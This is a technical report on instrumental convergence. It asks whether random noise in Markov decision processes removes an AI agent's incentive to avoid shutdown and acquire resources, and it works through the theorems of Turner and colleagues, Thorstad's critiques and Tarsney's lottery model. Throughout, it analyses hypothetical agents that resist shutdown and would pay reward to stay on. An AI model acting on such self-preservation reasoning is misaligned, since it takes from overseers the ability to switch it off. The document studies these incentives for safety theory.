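# Whether small random changes to an environment remove the incentive to stay alive and gain resources

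## The question and the model in which it is asked

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same means. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something else. Money is a familiar human example, since it is useful both for traveling and for endowing a library. Writers on artificial intelligence usually list staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, improving oneself and acquiring resources as instrumental goals that many agents would share. If the thesis is true, we can predict some things about a machine even when nobody knows its final goals.

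The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) gave the idea its first well-known form in *The Basic AI Drives*. He described several "drives", or tendencies that an advanced system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. One of his examples was a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play any more games once it is switched off, so any action that lets this happen scores very badly by its own standard. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, concluded that the robot would act strongly to prevent it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) stated the thesis more generally in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argued that certain instrumental values raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

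Self-preservation is the standard example because the argument for it needs few assumptions. Bostrom assumes only that the agent's goal extends some way into the future and that the agent, if it still exists then, can help achieve it. Even an agent built to place no value on its own survival would, in many conditions, still care about it "to some degree". *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) quotes Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead" and stresses that survival here is a means, not an end. Shutdown is also an easier case than power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that in many situations no usable notion of power ranks the agent's options. Few people would dispute that an agent can do more when it is on than when it is off.

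One exception, which Bostrom notes, is that software that can copy itself freely may have little reason to protect any particular copy. The argument for self-preservation always depends on a premise about how the world works. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, states this premise openly: the chess robot should avoid being turned off if "being turned off means that you play no chess". Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, likewise argue that a paperclip-making system has an incentive to preserve itself if it predicts that there would be fewer paperclips without it. Because such agents value survival as a means and not for its own sake, even a small random change in how the world works could in principle change what they have reason to do.

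### States, actions and rewards

To study whether small random changes to an environment remove an agent's incentive to stay alive and gain resources, we need a model that separates how the world works from the agent's goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares offered an early formal model centred on resources, but every action in it has a single certain result, so it cannot be used to study the effect of randomness. Most later work uses the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a finite list of states, a list of actions, and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the next state. These probabilities are called the dynamics. "Markov" means that they depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

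A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning each state a number, here between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent collects the number for its current state. A policy specifies the agent's action in each state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward. An agent "prefers" to stay on if the optimal policies keep it on. The term does not imply feelings such as fear.

In an MDP, the reward function gives each state a single number that combines everything the agent cares about. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to the informal argument on the grounds that an agent may have several goals, including respect for human preferences, so survival could help with one and hurt another. Because the reward function already weighs these goals against each other, the objection becomes a question about which reward functions real agents are likely to have. It doesn't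 change the calculation for any given reward function.

To define "collects the most", we also need a rule for weighing rewards now against rewards later. The discount rate, written γ (gamma), is the weight of the next step's reward relative to this step's. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 times as much as the same reward now; with γ = 0.99, it counts for about 0.90 times as much. The effective horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. A state that gives reward r at every step forever has a value of r/(1 − γ) to an agent already in it.

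At γ = 1 that sum has no limit, so the usual substitute is average reward, the long-run average per step. A policy's average reward depends only on its long-run state frequencies, the share of time it spends in each state in the long run. The technical papers call these frequencies recurrent state distributions. A policy that ends up alternating forever between two states has a frequency of one half for each, regardless of what happened before.

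### The shutdown fork

The smallest model that contains the choice at issue has a start state with two actions. One leads to a shutdown state, which the agent can never leave and which gives a reward of d at every step. The other leads to a junction, where the agent can choose any of k permanent outcomes, with rewards of r₁, r₂, …, rₖ per step.

The value of shutdown, d, measures how good the world is, by the agent's goal, once the agent is off. For some goals, this value is very high. For example, a machine whose only goal is a silent office might do best to switch itself off.

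Under average reward the junction does not count, so the agent prefers to stay on exactly when M, the largest of the k rewards, is greater than d. Suppose the goal is unknown and all the rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each of the k + 1 lasting states, including shutdown, is equally likely to have the largest reward. Shutdown is therefore best with probability 1/(k + 1), and staying on is best with probability k/(k + 1), which is 3/4 for three outcomes and 0.99 for 99. As a check, under the uniform distribution on [0, 1], all k rewards fall below a given d with probability d to the power k, which averages to 1/(k + 1) over all values of d.

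With k = 1 the answer is one half. In this model, the only advantage of staying on comes from the number of things an agent can do if it stays on.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; usually cited in its 2021 version) uses the term "optimality probability" for the chance that an action is optimal when the reward function is drawn at random. It also defines POWER, which is roughly the average reward that an agent can secure from a state across a range of goals. The two measures can rank actions differently, and optimality probability is the relevant one for what agents would choose. In one of the paper's small examples, an action leads to a POWER of 3/4 while its rival leads to 2/3, yet the first action is optimal with probability 1/3 and the rival with probability 2/3.

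The result depends on the agent's being far-sighted. With a discount rate below 1 the junction's own reward, j, counts too. Seen from the start, shutdown is worth γd/(1 − γ), and staying on is worth γj + γ²M/(1 − γ). Multiplying both by (1 − γ)/γ shows that the agent stays on when

(1 − γ)j + γM > d.

If all the rewards are uniform on [0, 1], the chance that d falls below a number in that range equals that number, so the probability of staying on is the average of the left-hand side, (1 − γ)/2 + γk/(k + 1). For k = 3 this is 0.725 at γ = 0.9 and about 0.748 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0 it is one half for every k, because an agent that looks one step ahead compares only the junction with shutdown. Turner and colleagues make the same observation about short-sighted agents in their own example. The formula for the fork and the costs worked out below are calculations made for this report, not published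 findings.

### Three ways for the incentive to fail

Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most goals make it optimal to avoid shutdown. Their theorems allow for randomness, but uneven randomness causes trouble. For instance, a ghost in the video game Pac-Man that moves at random gives each region of the maze slightly different odds. In their discussion of future work, they concede that "irregular stochasticity" can make the similarity requirement of their main theorem hard to satisfy, because the long-run frequencies on one side must exactly match frequencies on the other when the states are relabeled. They leave sets that are only "almost similar" to later research.

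In the fork, a small random change looks very slight. Suppose the three outcomes no longer last perfectly, so that an agent that aims to remain in one of them spends 99.2, 98.7 or 99.0 per cent of its time there, depending on which it chose, and the rest elsewhere. Hardly any real environment would have exactly equal odds, so if the incentive to avoid shutdown held only where the symmetry is exact, the theorems would describe a set of special cases. The question is whether the incentive survives when the symmetry is slightly broken, and "survive" can mean several things here.

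One claim is that the proof still applies after small random changes to the environment. A theorem of this kind shows that the symmetry is sufficient for the tendency, so when the symmetry fails, the tendency may or may not be present. Similarly, the rule that numbers ending in 4 are even does not apply to 36, which is still even. The concession by Turner and colleagues is about the proof.

Another possibility is that the preference for staying on survives. For a single goal, this means that staying on is still optimal after the dynamics change. For goals in general, it means that the optimality probability of staying on is still well above one half. Either claim needs a calculation, because randomness can affect some options more than others. In *Instrumental Divergence*, a decision-theoretic study of agents with randomly selected desires, Gallow finds that such agents are biased towards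 choices that leave less up to chance. If noise mainly affects agents that stay on, it might conceivably make shutdown more attractive, because the outcome of shutdown is certain.

A good measure of the strength of the preference is the largest one-off loss of reward that an agent would accept, at the moment of choice, to avoid shutdown. The share of goals does not measure this. For a goal with d = 0.5, j = 0.5 and M = 0.75, at γ = 0.99, the agent would give up about 24.5 units of reward to stay on, although a single step yields at most 1. If M is 0.501 instead, the agent still prefers to stay on but would give up only about 0.1. The table gives the average loss over all goals with uniform rewards, and counts a preference for shutdown as negative.

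| Lasting outcomes (k) | Probability of staying on, average reward | Probability of staying on, γ = 0.99 | Average one-off cost worth paying, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.748 | 24.5 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.896 | 39.2 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.985 | 48.0 |

When the number of outcomes rises from nine to 99, the probability that shutdown is best under average reward falls by a factor of ten, while the average loss worth accepting rises by less than a quarter. That loss never exceeds about 49, however many outcomes there are. Average reward cannot measure the strength of the incentive because it ignores everything temporary. An agent that cares only about the long-run average would accept any finite one-off loss for any improvement in that average, however small. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, uses "strength" differently, to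 mean the proportion of goals or parameter settings that lead to power-seeking.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that matter for predicting an agent's behaviour: that something would help with many goals, that agents are likely to pursue it, and that they would pursue it to a catastrophic degree. He remarks that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank for it because he has other values. In an MDP, those values would already be in the reward function. But an agent can also decline to rob the bank because there is too little money in it to be worth the trouble.

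The fork can show that case without any noise. Suppose that all rewards lie between 0.50 and 0.51 instead of between 0 and 1. With k = 3 and γ = 0.99, for about three in four goals, the agent still prefers to stay on. But the average reward it would give up to stay on drops from 24.5 units to about 0.25, so its operators could usually get it to switch off by offering a small reward for doing so.

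## What "most goals" means, and what counts as an outcome

In the shutdown fork, staying on is optimal for k/(k + 1) of all goals. That fraction depends on how we weight the goals, since there are infinitely many reward functions, and on how finely we divide the world into states. Either choice can change the fraction much more than a small random change to the environment would. Calculations without a named source are not published findings.

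### Distributions and orbits

An action's optimality probability can depend heavily on the distribution from which we draw the goal. In the fork with three outcomes, if all the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, staying on is optimal under average reward with probability 0.75. If the designers try to make shutdown attractive, so that the shutdown reward d is uniform between 0.9 and 1 and the other rewards are unchanged, that probability falls to 0.14.

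Turner and colleagues wanted a claim that would hold whatever one believes about the agent's goal, so they counted reward functions within orbits. The orbit of a reward function contains every reward function that assigns the same rewards to the states, in any order. For example, in the fork with two outcomes, A and B, a goal might give 0.9 to shutdown, 0.6 to A and 0.2 to B. Its orbit over these three lasting states has six members.

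| Shutdown | Outcome A | Outcome B | Best action under average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Shut down |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Shut down |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | Stay on |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 | Stay on |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Stay on |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Stay on |

The original goal favours shutdown, but four of the six arrangements favour staying on. The full model also has a start state and a junction, so five different rewards can be arranged in 120 ways. Neither of these states affects average reward, so the proportion stays the same, and 80 arrangements favour staying on while 40 favour shutdown.

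In the paper's definition, "most" goals favour one action over another if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour the first action as strictly favour the second. This is weaker than the usual meaning of "most", because an even split passes, and so does an orbit in which every member is indifferent. But it is stronger in one respect, because it has to hold in every orbit, however odd the goal. The symmetry theorems prove that this condition holds in certain environments.

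The two ways of counting agree when the distribution makes every arrangement of the same rewards across states equally likely. The optimality probability is then the average of the orbit shares. In the fork, every orbit without ties has the share k/(k + 1), so this symmetry is enough and the earlier assumption that the rewards are independent was unnecessary.

The two meanings of "most goals" differ when the distribution favours some states, as it did when the designers made shutdown attractive. Turner and colleagues deal with this by permuting the distribution too. That example has four lasting states, and the favoured range from 0.9 to 1 could have been assigned to any of them. Staying on is the more likely choice in three of the four cases. That count is correct, but someone who knows which distribution is the right one can ignore the other three.

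### POWER

Turner and colleagues define POWER exactly as follows. For one goal, let V*(s) be the largest discounted total of reward that any policy can collect from state s, and let R(s) be the reward of s itself. Then

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average over goals of [V*(s) − R(s)].

The subtraction removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer influence, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step. When rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the fork's shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw, and the junction has a POWER of k/(k + 1), the average of the largest of k draws.

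That second number happens to equal the optimality probability of staying on under average reward, but POWER and optimality probability are different measures. In the paper's counterexample, the action with more POWER is optimal for fewer goals. A small environment reproduces the counterexample's numbers. One action leads to a waiting room, where the agent can stay forever or move on to a hall. The other leads straight to the hall, where the agent chooses one of two permanent outcomes. The agent has three lasting states available from the waiting room and two from the hall, so with uniform rewards and γ close to 1, their POWER is 3/4 and 2/3.

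For one goal in three, the waiting room has the largest reward of the three lasting states, and the agent should go there and stay. For the rest, one of the two outcomes beyond the hall is best, and the agent should go directly to the hall, because going through the waiting room would mean a step with a lower reward. The room with more options is therefore a detour for most goals. The example needs a discount rate just below 1, because under pure average reward the detour doesn't lower the average, and entering the waiting room is never the worse choice.

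POWER also counts outcomes that an agent doesn't know how to reach. Turner and colleagues compare this to a lottery, where some choice of ticket would win but we wouldn't say the buyer has the power to win. They describe an environment with five final states, two of which the agent can reach only by picking one particular action out of an astronomical number. With uniform rewards, the average reward is 1/2 for an agent that acts at random, 3/4 for one that has found the three easy states, and 5/6 for one that knows all five. So for a real agent in the fork, k should be the number of outcomes it can find.

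### Dividing up the world

In the fork, shutdown was a single state, but a machine can be off in many ways, such as at noon or at midnight, or with its last report finished or unfinished. Suppose the model has a separate state for each of n ways of being off, each with its own independent reward. If the agent can choose among them, there are k + n lasting states, and staying on is best with probability k/(k + n). With three outcomes from staying on and three kinds of shutdown, the preference for staying on disappears. With ten kinds of shutdown, most goals favour switching off.

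If chance picks the kind of shutdown, staying on becomes more likely to be best instead. Switching off is then worth the average of n rewards, which is rarely close to 1. For k = 3 and uniform rewards, all three outcomes fall below this average with probability 1/8 + 1/(8n), so staying on is best with probability 7/8 − 1/(8n).

| Kinds of shutdown (n), with k = 3 | Staying on is best if the agent picks the kind | Staying on is best if chance picks the kind |
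|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.87 |

An agent that is off makes no more choices, so the last column is usually the better model of shutdown. The middle column applies if the agent can arrange its own shutdown, for instance by deciding what to leave running.

The last column depends on the uniform distribution, and the result for a single orbit can differ from the optimality probability. For example, when n = 10, a goal might give a reward of 1 in one lasting state and 0 everywhere else. The rewarding state can be in any of 13 places. In three of them, it is one of the outcomes open to a running agent, so the agent should stay on. In the other ten, it is a kind of shutdown, and the agent should switch off because a one-in-ten chance of the reward is better than none. Shutdown is therefore best for ten of the 13 goals in this orbit,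 although staying on is best for 86 per cent of goals under the uniform distribution.

At γ = 0.99, the agents that want to stay on would give up about 98 units of reward to do so, while those that want to switch off would give up only about 9.9. Neither an orbit count nor optimality probability measures this difference in the strength of the preferences.

Splitting an outcome doesn't change what is best for a particular goal. If an agent doesn't care whether the lights are on, "off with the lights on" and "off with the lights off" have the same reward. The split changes the count only because we assumed that the new states have independent rewards. The same is true of the k outcomes of staying on. If they fall into c groups, and outcomes in the same group always have the same reward, then staying on is best for a share c/(c + 1) of goals, however large k is.

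Thorstad builds an objection on this, called the Dreamland Problem. He replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Each state stands for some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most goals favour entering it. If we accept this result, the danger has an easy remedy, because designers can offer their machines a Dreamland. Another response is that a sophisticated agent would see that the states are all much alike and would value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy for this response, but he points out that it gives up the style of counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

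Each answer is partly right. Dreamland is a different environment from shutdown, not just a more detailed description of it, because the agent keeps acting there. An agent with strong and varied preferences among ways of counting sheep would be right to enter. Few goals that anyone would give a machine include such preferences, but many distinguish among the things a running machine could do in the outside world. This is a claim about which goals are likely, and counting states can't establish it.

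### States that record the past

The objection extends to a case where no state offers more than any other. Suppose each state includes a complete record of the agent's past actions. Two different sequences of actions can then never lead to the same state, so the states form a tree whose branches never rejoin. If the agent always has b actions to choose from, the tree beyond every state has the same shape. With independent rewards, every state then has the same POWER, and each action is optimal with probability 1/b. In a fork with two actions at every step, exactly half of all goals would favour staying on. Adding the record therefore seems enough to remove instrumental convergence, even though it changes nothing that happens in the environment. In a deterministic world whose past can be worked out from its present, the physical state already contains such a record.

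One reply is that the tree is regular only if the agent's choices keep leaving traces after shutdown. A security camera, for example, has no more choices to record once the robot is off. If the record stops branching at shutdown, shutting down leads to a single line of states, while staying on still leads to a tree. Suppose that each new state has its own reward, drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, and that a running agent has two actions at each step. An agent that is off averages about 1/2 per step, while a running agent can average at least 2/3 by always taking the better of the next two rewards. At γ = 0.99 these averages vary by only about 0.02 from one goal to another, so nearly every goal favours staying on.

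In some models, the agent keeps making choices whatever happens. Suppose a chatbot's whole environment is the sequence of its messages, and nothing a customer does can prevent the next one. Most goals over such sequences favour no particular message, so this environment has no instrumental convergence. If the customer can close the window, the branches that follow each message are no longer equal, and the argument for staying on applies again. On this view, an analyst can't choose just any state description, because the environment determines what the agent can affect and the agent's representation determines what its goals can be about.

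Another reply concerns the goals themselves. A goal about the world, such as keeping a room warm, gives the same reward to all histories that leave the room equally warm. Carrying a distribution over such goals into the tree leaves the optimality probabilities unchanged. Independent rewards instead describe goals that depend on the exact order in which the agent pressed its buttons. With two actions and 20 steps there are 1,048,576 possible histories, and a typical goal of this kind needs a separate number for each. Nobody would write down such a goal, and it's hard to see how training would produce one. This reply seems right, but it requires giving simple goals more weight than complicated ones, whereas an orbit gives all its members equal weight.

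### From counting goals to predicting agents

An agent maximises its own reward function, and the permutations don't affect its choices, so Thorstad calls them "motivationally inert". His example is an agent that prefers shutdown because it values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. If we swap that 3 with the 1 of a state in the room to the agent's right, we get a different agent that would go right, but we can't infer from this what the original agent will do.

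We might still learn from the permutations what sort of agent we could easily have built. Thorstad doubts this too, and gives the example of a person who can either help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the values gives a person who would rather rob her. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, there are 24 ways to assign the four values, and 18 of them favour a crime. The share of permutations that favour a crime has risen from a half to three quarters, just as it does in the fork when k goes from 1 to 3, but having more crimes to choose from hardly makes the person more likely to commit one.

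Thorstad (2024) made an earlier form of this argument in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. Thorstad observed that the claim about permutations can predict something only if it means that designers and training environments could easily have produced a permuted goal. But we want to know what will happen given the judgement that designers actually exercise. In a later paper, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli conjectured that different settings of the reward function would train different internal goals into an agent, so developers could turn trained agents towards many different ends. That would connect the claim about permutations to training, but Thorstad answers that the conjecture goes well beyond what they proved.

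Turner and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They note that counting every permutation equally is a choice, that some permutations may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they reply that the permutations that don't reward harmful behaviour may still be hard to find. So the count is best used as a starting point, before we consider anything designers do.

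The starting point matters more when designers fail more often. Suppose they give the agent a goal for which shutdown is best with probability p, and that otherwise its goal comes from a distribution that treats all states alike. If staying on leaves k outcomes available, the agent prefers to stay on with probability (1 − p)k/(k + 1). With p = 0.9, this is 0.075 for three outcomes and 0.099 for 99, so raising p to 0.95 makes more difference than the 96 extra outcomes do. The fraction k/(k + 1) applies only when designers fail, and only if their failures are spread evenly over the permutations. In a near miss, shutdown might still be best under the resulting goal, or its ranking might be the only thing the designers got wrong.

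Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* defends a version of the thesis that doesn't require Markov decision processes or discounted rewards. His agents choose among lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. He calls a goal "randomly generated" if it is drawn from any distribution that treats outcomes alike, rules out no region of possible goals, and almost never makes the agent indifferent to everything. He uses this assumption to represent ignorance of an agent's goals and ask what we could still predict. He stresses that he isn't claiming real systems' goals will be anything like this.

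An agent that is destroyed has no choices left, so only one lottery remains. Tarsney assumes, with some idealisation, that a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing. Survival then gives it every lottery that destruction would, and others as well. It is never worse and is better for some goals, so a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. The fork is less favourable to survival, because an agent that stays on there can never reach the shutdown state later. If it could, then under average reward the k/(k + 1) of goals that favour staying on would still favour it, and the rest would be indifferent.

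Tarsney proves, however, that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof uses a choice between two kinds of influence, which we can illustrate with four outcomes. In the first situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. If the agent's goal is easy to satisfy, with three outcomes worth 1 and one worth 0, it prefers the first situation, because ruling out the bad outcome has an expected value of 1 and making a good one more likely has an expected value of 5/6. If its goal is hard to satisfy, with one outcome worth 1 and three worth 0, the expected values are 1/3 and 1/2, so it prefers the second.

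The agent prefers the power to rule out under all four permutations of the easy goal, while it prefers the power to raise under all four permutations of the hard goal. The two orbits give opposite results, so orbit counting can't settle this choice either. We would have to know whether the agent is likely to have an easy goal or a hard one.

Having more options of a kind isn't always enough, either. In another of Tarsney's examples, one action gives three outcomes the probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The rival action offers a choice of two lotteries over the same outcomes. The first swaps the probabilities of the first two outcomes, giving 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and the second gives 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. A random agent is still equally likely to take either action. It takes the first action if it prefers the first outcome to the second, and the rival if it prefers the second to the first. The rival's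 extra lottery doesn't change this because it appeals only to agents that would have taken the rival anyway.

Tarsney responds to his own negative result by arguing that the ranking still has a highest position. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would be in a position at least as good as any other for every goal. Near-certainty would be almost as good, so the thesis predicts most about agents with a real chance of achieving it. It may predict little about a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things they want.

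Shutdown is much easier to compare with staying on, because it leads to only one lottery. The weak point is the assumption that a running agent can reproduce this lottery exactly by doing nothing. An idle machine still uses electricity and its operators' attention, so the match is never perfect. Staying on can still be better if the agent has enough influence to make up the difference. Suppose doing nothing shifts at most 0.01 of probability compared with being off, while a running agent can move 0.05 from its worst outcome to its best. The mismatch lowers its expected value by at most 0.01 times the difference in value between those two outcomes, and its influence raises it by 0.05 times that difference. Staying on is then better under every goal that isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

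## Exact symmetry, and how a little randomness breaks it

Turner and colleagues derive the tendency to avoid shutdown from three results. Each compares the futures open to an agent after one action with those open after another, and requires the larger set of futures to contain an exact copy of the smaller one. The proofs work by swapping the rewards of matching states, so they don't apply if the match is only approximate.

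### Swapping two rewards

In the shutdown fork with two outcomes, A and B, the agent can end in shutdown, in A or in B. The long-run frequencies of shutdown, A and B for these three endings are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The start and the junction have a frequency of zero because the agent passes through them only once. A policy's average reward is the sum of each state's reward multiplied by its frequency.

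If a goal strictly favours shutdown, then d is greater than the reward of either outcome. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and A gives A the reward d and gives shutdown A's old, smaller reward, so the new goal strictly favours staying on. For example, a goal that gives 0.9 to shutdown, 0.6 to A and 0.2 to B becomes one that gives 0.6 to shutdown, 0.9 to A and 0.2 to B. A second swap restores the original goal, so two different goals can't become the same one. Every goal that strictly favours shutdown therefore has its own partner in the same orbit that strictly favours staying on, so goals that favour shutdown can't be a majority in any orbit.

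Swapping shutdown with B gives a second partner, which always differs from the first because its highest reward is at B instead of A. With k outcomes, each goal that favours shutdown has k separate partners, which gives the fraction k/(k + 1). Turner and colleagues leave open whether an environment with a million suitable relabellings has a stronger tendency than an environment with one. In the fork, more relabellings do strengthen the tendency, at least when we count goals.

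The same argument works for larger sets of futures. Let D′ be the set of long-run frequencies open to the agent after one action, and D the set open to it after another. Write W(D, R) for the highest average reward that goal R allows within D. Let φ be a relabelling that swaps some states in pairs and leaves the others alone, and suppose that it turns every member of D′ into a member of D. If R favours D′, so that W(D′, R) > W(D, R), then

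W(D, φR) ≥ W(φD′, φR) = W(D′, R) > W(D, R) ≥ W(φD′, R) = W(D′, φR).

So the relabelled goal φR favours D. The two equalities hold because relabelling the states and the rewards together changes nothing. The second equality also needs φ to undo itself when applied twice, which is why the paper uses only relabellings that swap states in pairs. Both "≥" steps hold because D contains all of the copy φD′, so the best member of D is at least as good as the best in the copy. If a frequency in the copy is 0.900 and the nearest one in D is 0.899, D no longer contains the copy, and neither step is justified.

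### The three results and their conditions

Theorem 6.13, the main result, is about average reward. Let RSD(s) be the set of all long-run frequencies that the agent can bring about from state s, and let D and D′ be two subsets of it. The theorem has two conditions:

1. D contains a copy of D′, which means that φD′ ⊆ D for some relabelling φ of the kind just described.
2. No state that appears in D or D′ also appears in any other member of RSD(s) that is uniquely best for some goal.

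It follows that P(D, average) ≥ P(D′, average) for most goals, where P is the optimality probability under average reward and "most" has the orbit-counting sense. If D also has a member outside the copy that is uniquely best for some goal, the reverse inequality does not hold for most goals.

The second condition prevents a third option from interfering with the comparison. Suppose an agent can stop at A for good or go to B, where it can either stay or alternate between B and C, which always leads back to B. With independent uniform rewards, stopping at A is best with probability 5/12, staying at B with probability 1/3, and alternating with probability 1/4. B is best less often than A, even though the two look like perfect copies, because alternating displaces B as the best option more often than it displaces A. If D includes every option available after going to B, the condition holds, and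 D is best with probability 7/12, against 5/12 for A.

Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to single states. Suppose that from s the agent can bring about two different certain endings: it can reach state x with probability 1 and stay there for good, and it can do the same for state y. Then for most goals

P(everything in RSD(s) except ending in x, average) ≥ P(ending in x, average).

If a third state has the same property, the reverse relation does not hold. The relabelling swaps x and y, and the theorem's second condition holds automatically because the two sets together make up all of RSD(s).

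Proposition 6.9 covers every discount rate, so it has to keep track of when the agent visits each state as well as how often. For each policy and each state, add up the probabilities that the agent is in that state at step 0, 1, 2 and so on, weighted by 1, γ, γ² and so on. Let F(a) be the set of these discounted visit counts for all policies that take action a in state s. If F(a) contains a copy of F(a′), two conclusions follow, each with a further condition:

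1. If the agent can't return to s after taking a′, then for most goal distributions a leads to at least as much expected POWER as a′.
2. If the agent can reach the states that follow a or a′ only by taking one of these actions in s, or an action with the same transition probabilities as one of them, then for most goals P(a, γ) ≥ P(a′, γ).

Both relations hold for every γ from 0 to 1. If F(a) also has a member outside the copy that is uniquely best for some goal and some discount rate, then the reverse relations fail for every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

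The copy requirement is so strict here that even the shutdown fork, which has no randomness, doesn't meet it. Shutdown starts at the first step, while the lasting outcomes start at the second, after the junction, so no relabelling can match their discounted visit counts. Swapping the rewards can also fail to change the agent's choice. At γ = 0.5, suppose a goal gives 1 to shutdown, 0.9 to outcome A, and 0 to the junction and every other outcome. After we swap the rewards of shutdown and A, shutdown is worth 0.9 per step and staying on is worth only 0.5, so the agent still shuts down.

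Adding a one-step "powering down" state before shutdown restores the match. The relabelling then swaps this state with the junction, and shutdown with A, so the proposition applies at every discount rate. Turner and colleagues say the symmetries that Proposition 6.9 requires are hard to satisfy. They expect Theorem 6.13 to be more widely useful because many environments are spatially regular. Their example is a robot that moves without error through three similar rooms, where renumbering the rooms turns the frequencies in one room into those in another.

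### Deterministic Pac-Man

The corollary is about where agents end up, and inferring what they do takes another step. Imagine a one-way street with five parking spaces, the last of which is shutdown. For four goals in five, the best space is not the last one, as the corollary leads us to expect. But if agents start at the first space, the best space is also further along for four goals in five, so most agents drive towards shutdown even though few of them will park there.

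Turner and colleagues use the fact that an agent can't leave a terminal state to move from conclusions about where an agent ends up to conclusions about how it acts. A robot that would rather not end up idling in the middle of a room may still cross the middle to get somewhere else. But it can't pass through shutdown, so if its best ending is somewhere else, it has to avoid shutdown.

They apply this reasoning to Pac-Man, keeping the game's rules of movement but removing its score, so the agent could have any goal. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a terminal "game over" state that shows the final positions. In the position they discuss, going left kills the player at once, while going elsewhere lets the player reach thousands of other long-run frequencies. Many of these are certain endings, so by the corollary, avoiding the move left is optimal under average reward for most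 goals.

The corollary applies to Pac-Man only because the final screen shows the positions. While the player is alive, the ghosts keep moving, so the game never stays in one state. The certain endings that the corollary needs are therefore mostly other "game over" screens. The corollary shows that for most goals, dying here and now is not the best choice, but for some of those goals it is better to die in a different corner later. If every death led to the same blank screen, that screen would be the only certain ending of this kind, and the corollary would no longer apply even though nothing in the game is random.

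### A ghost that moves at random

In online discussion, readers of the paper raised an objection based on one rule change, under which at least one ghost would be moving at random at any given time. The player could still die at once by going left. If the screen freezes at the moment of the collision, that screen has a long-run frequency of 1 and every other state has a frequency of 0.

Every policy that avoids this death produces a list of frequencies with at least two nonzero entries. The state of the game includes the positions of the ghosts, so a player who means to die in a particular corner can't be certain which final screen will appear. It might be one of four, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A player who survives forever has frequencies spread over many living states.

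A relabelling only changes which state has which number. It can turn a list with a single 1 into another list with a single 1, but it can't split the 1 into 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. So nothing on the survival side is a copy of "dead for certain", and neither Theorem 6.13 nor Proposition 6.9 applies to this choice. Corollary 6.14 doesn't apply either, because it requires two certain endings and the player now has only one.

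The objection extends well beyond one video game to any model whose state includes something random that continues for as long as the agent runs. For example, the shutdown fork could include a fair coin that flips at every step while the machine is on and stops when it is off. Each outcome where the machine stays on would then have two states, heads and tails, each with a frequency of one half, while shutdown would still have a single state with a frequency of 1. The coin affects nothing else in the world, but none of those outcomes would be an exact copy of shutdown any longer.

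The coin makes the symmetry condition fail completely, but how much it changes the preference for staying on depends on whether goals reward heads and tails differently. If they reward both equally, staying on is still best for three goals in four when k = 3. If heads and tails have independent uniform rewards, each outcome of staying on is worth the average of two draws, and the probability that staying on is best falls to 0.675.

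In a random world, shutdown is one of the hardest cases for the theorem, because it is the only option whose result is still certain. It had seemed the easiest case because a single state is the simplest thing to copy.

### Regular and irregular noise

The theorems allow randomness as long as it follows the same pattern on both sides of a choice. Suppose an agent chooses between a left door, which leads to one room, and a right door, which leads to a choice of two rooms. Each room has two spots, and the agent spends 90 per cent of its time at whichever spot it aims for and 10 per cent at the other.

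The possible frequencies for the left room are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), and each room on the right has the same ones. If we relabel the left room's spots as the spots of one of the right-hand rooms, we get an exact copy of that room, so Theorem 6.13 applies in full. With independent rewards from the same continuous distribution, each of the three rooms is equally likely to be the best, so the right-hand door is best with probability 2/3. The same proof works for 80 and 20 per cent, or any other split that all three rooms share.

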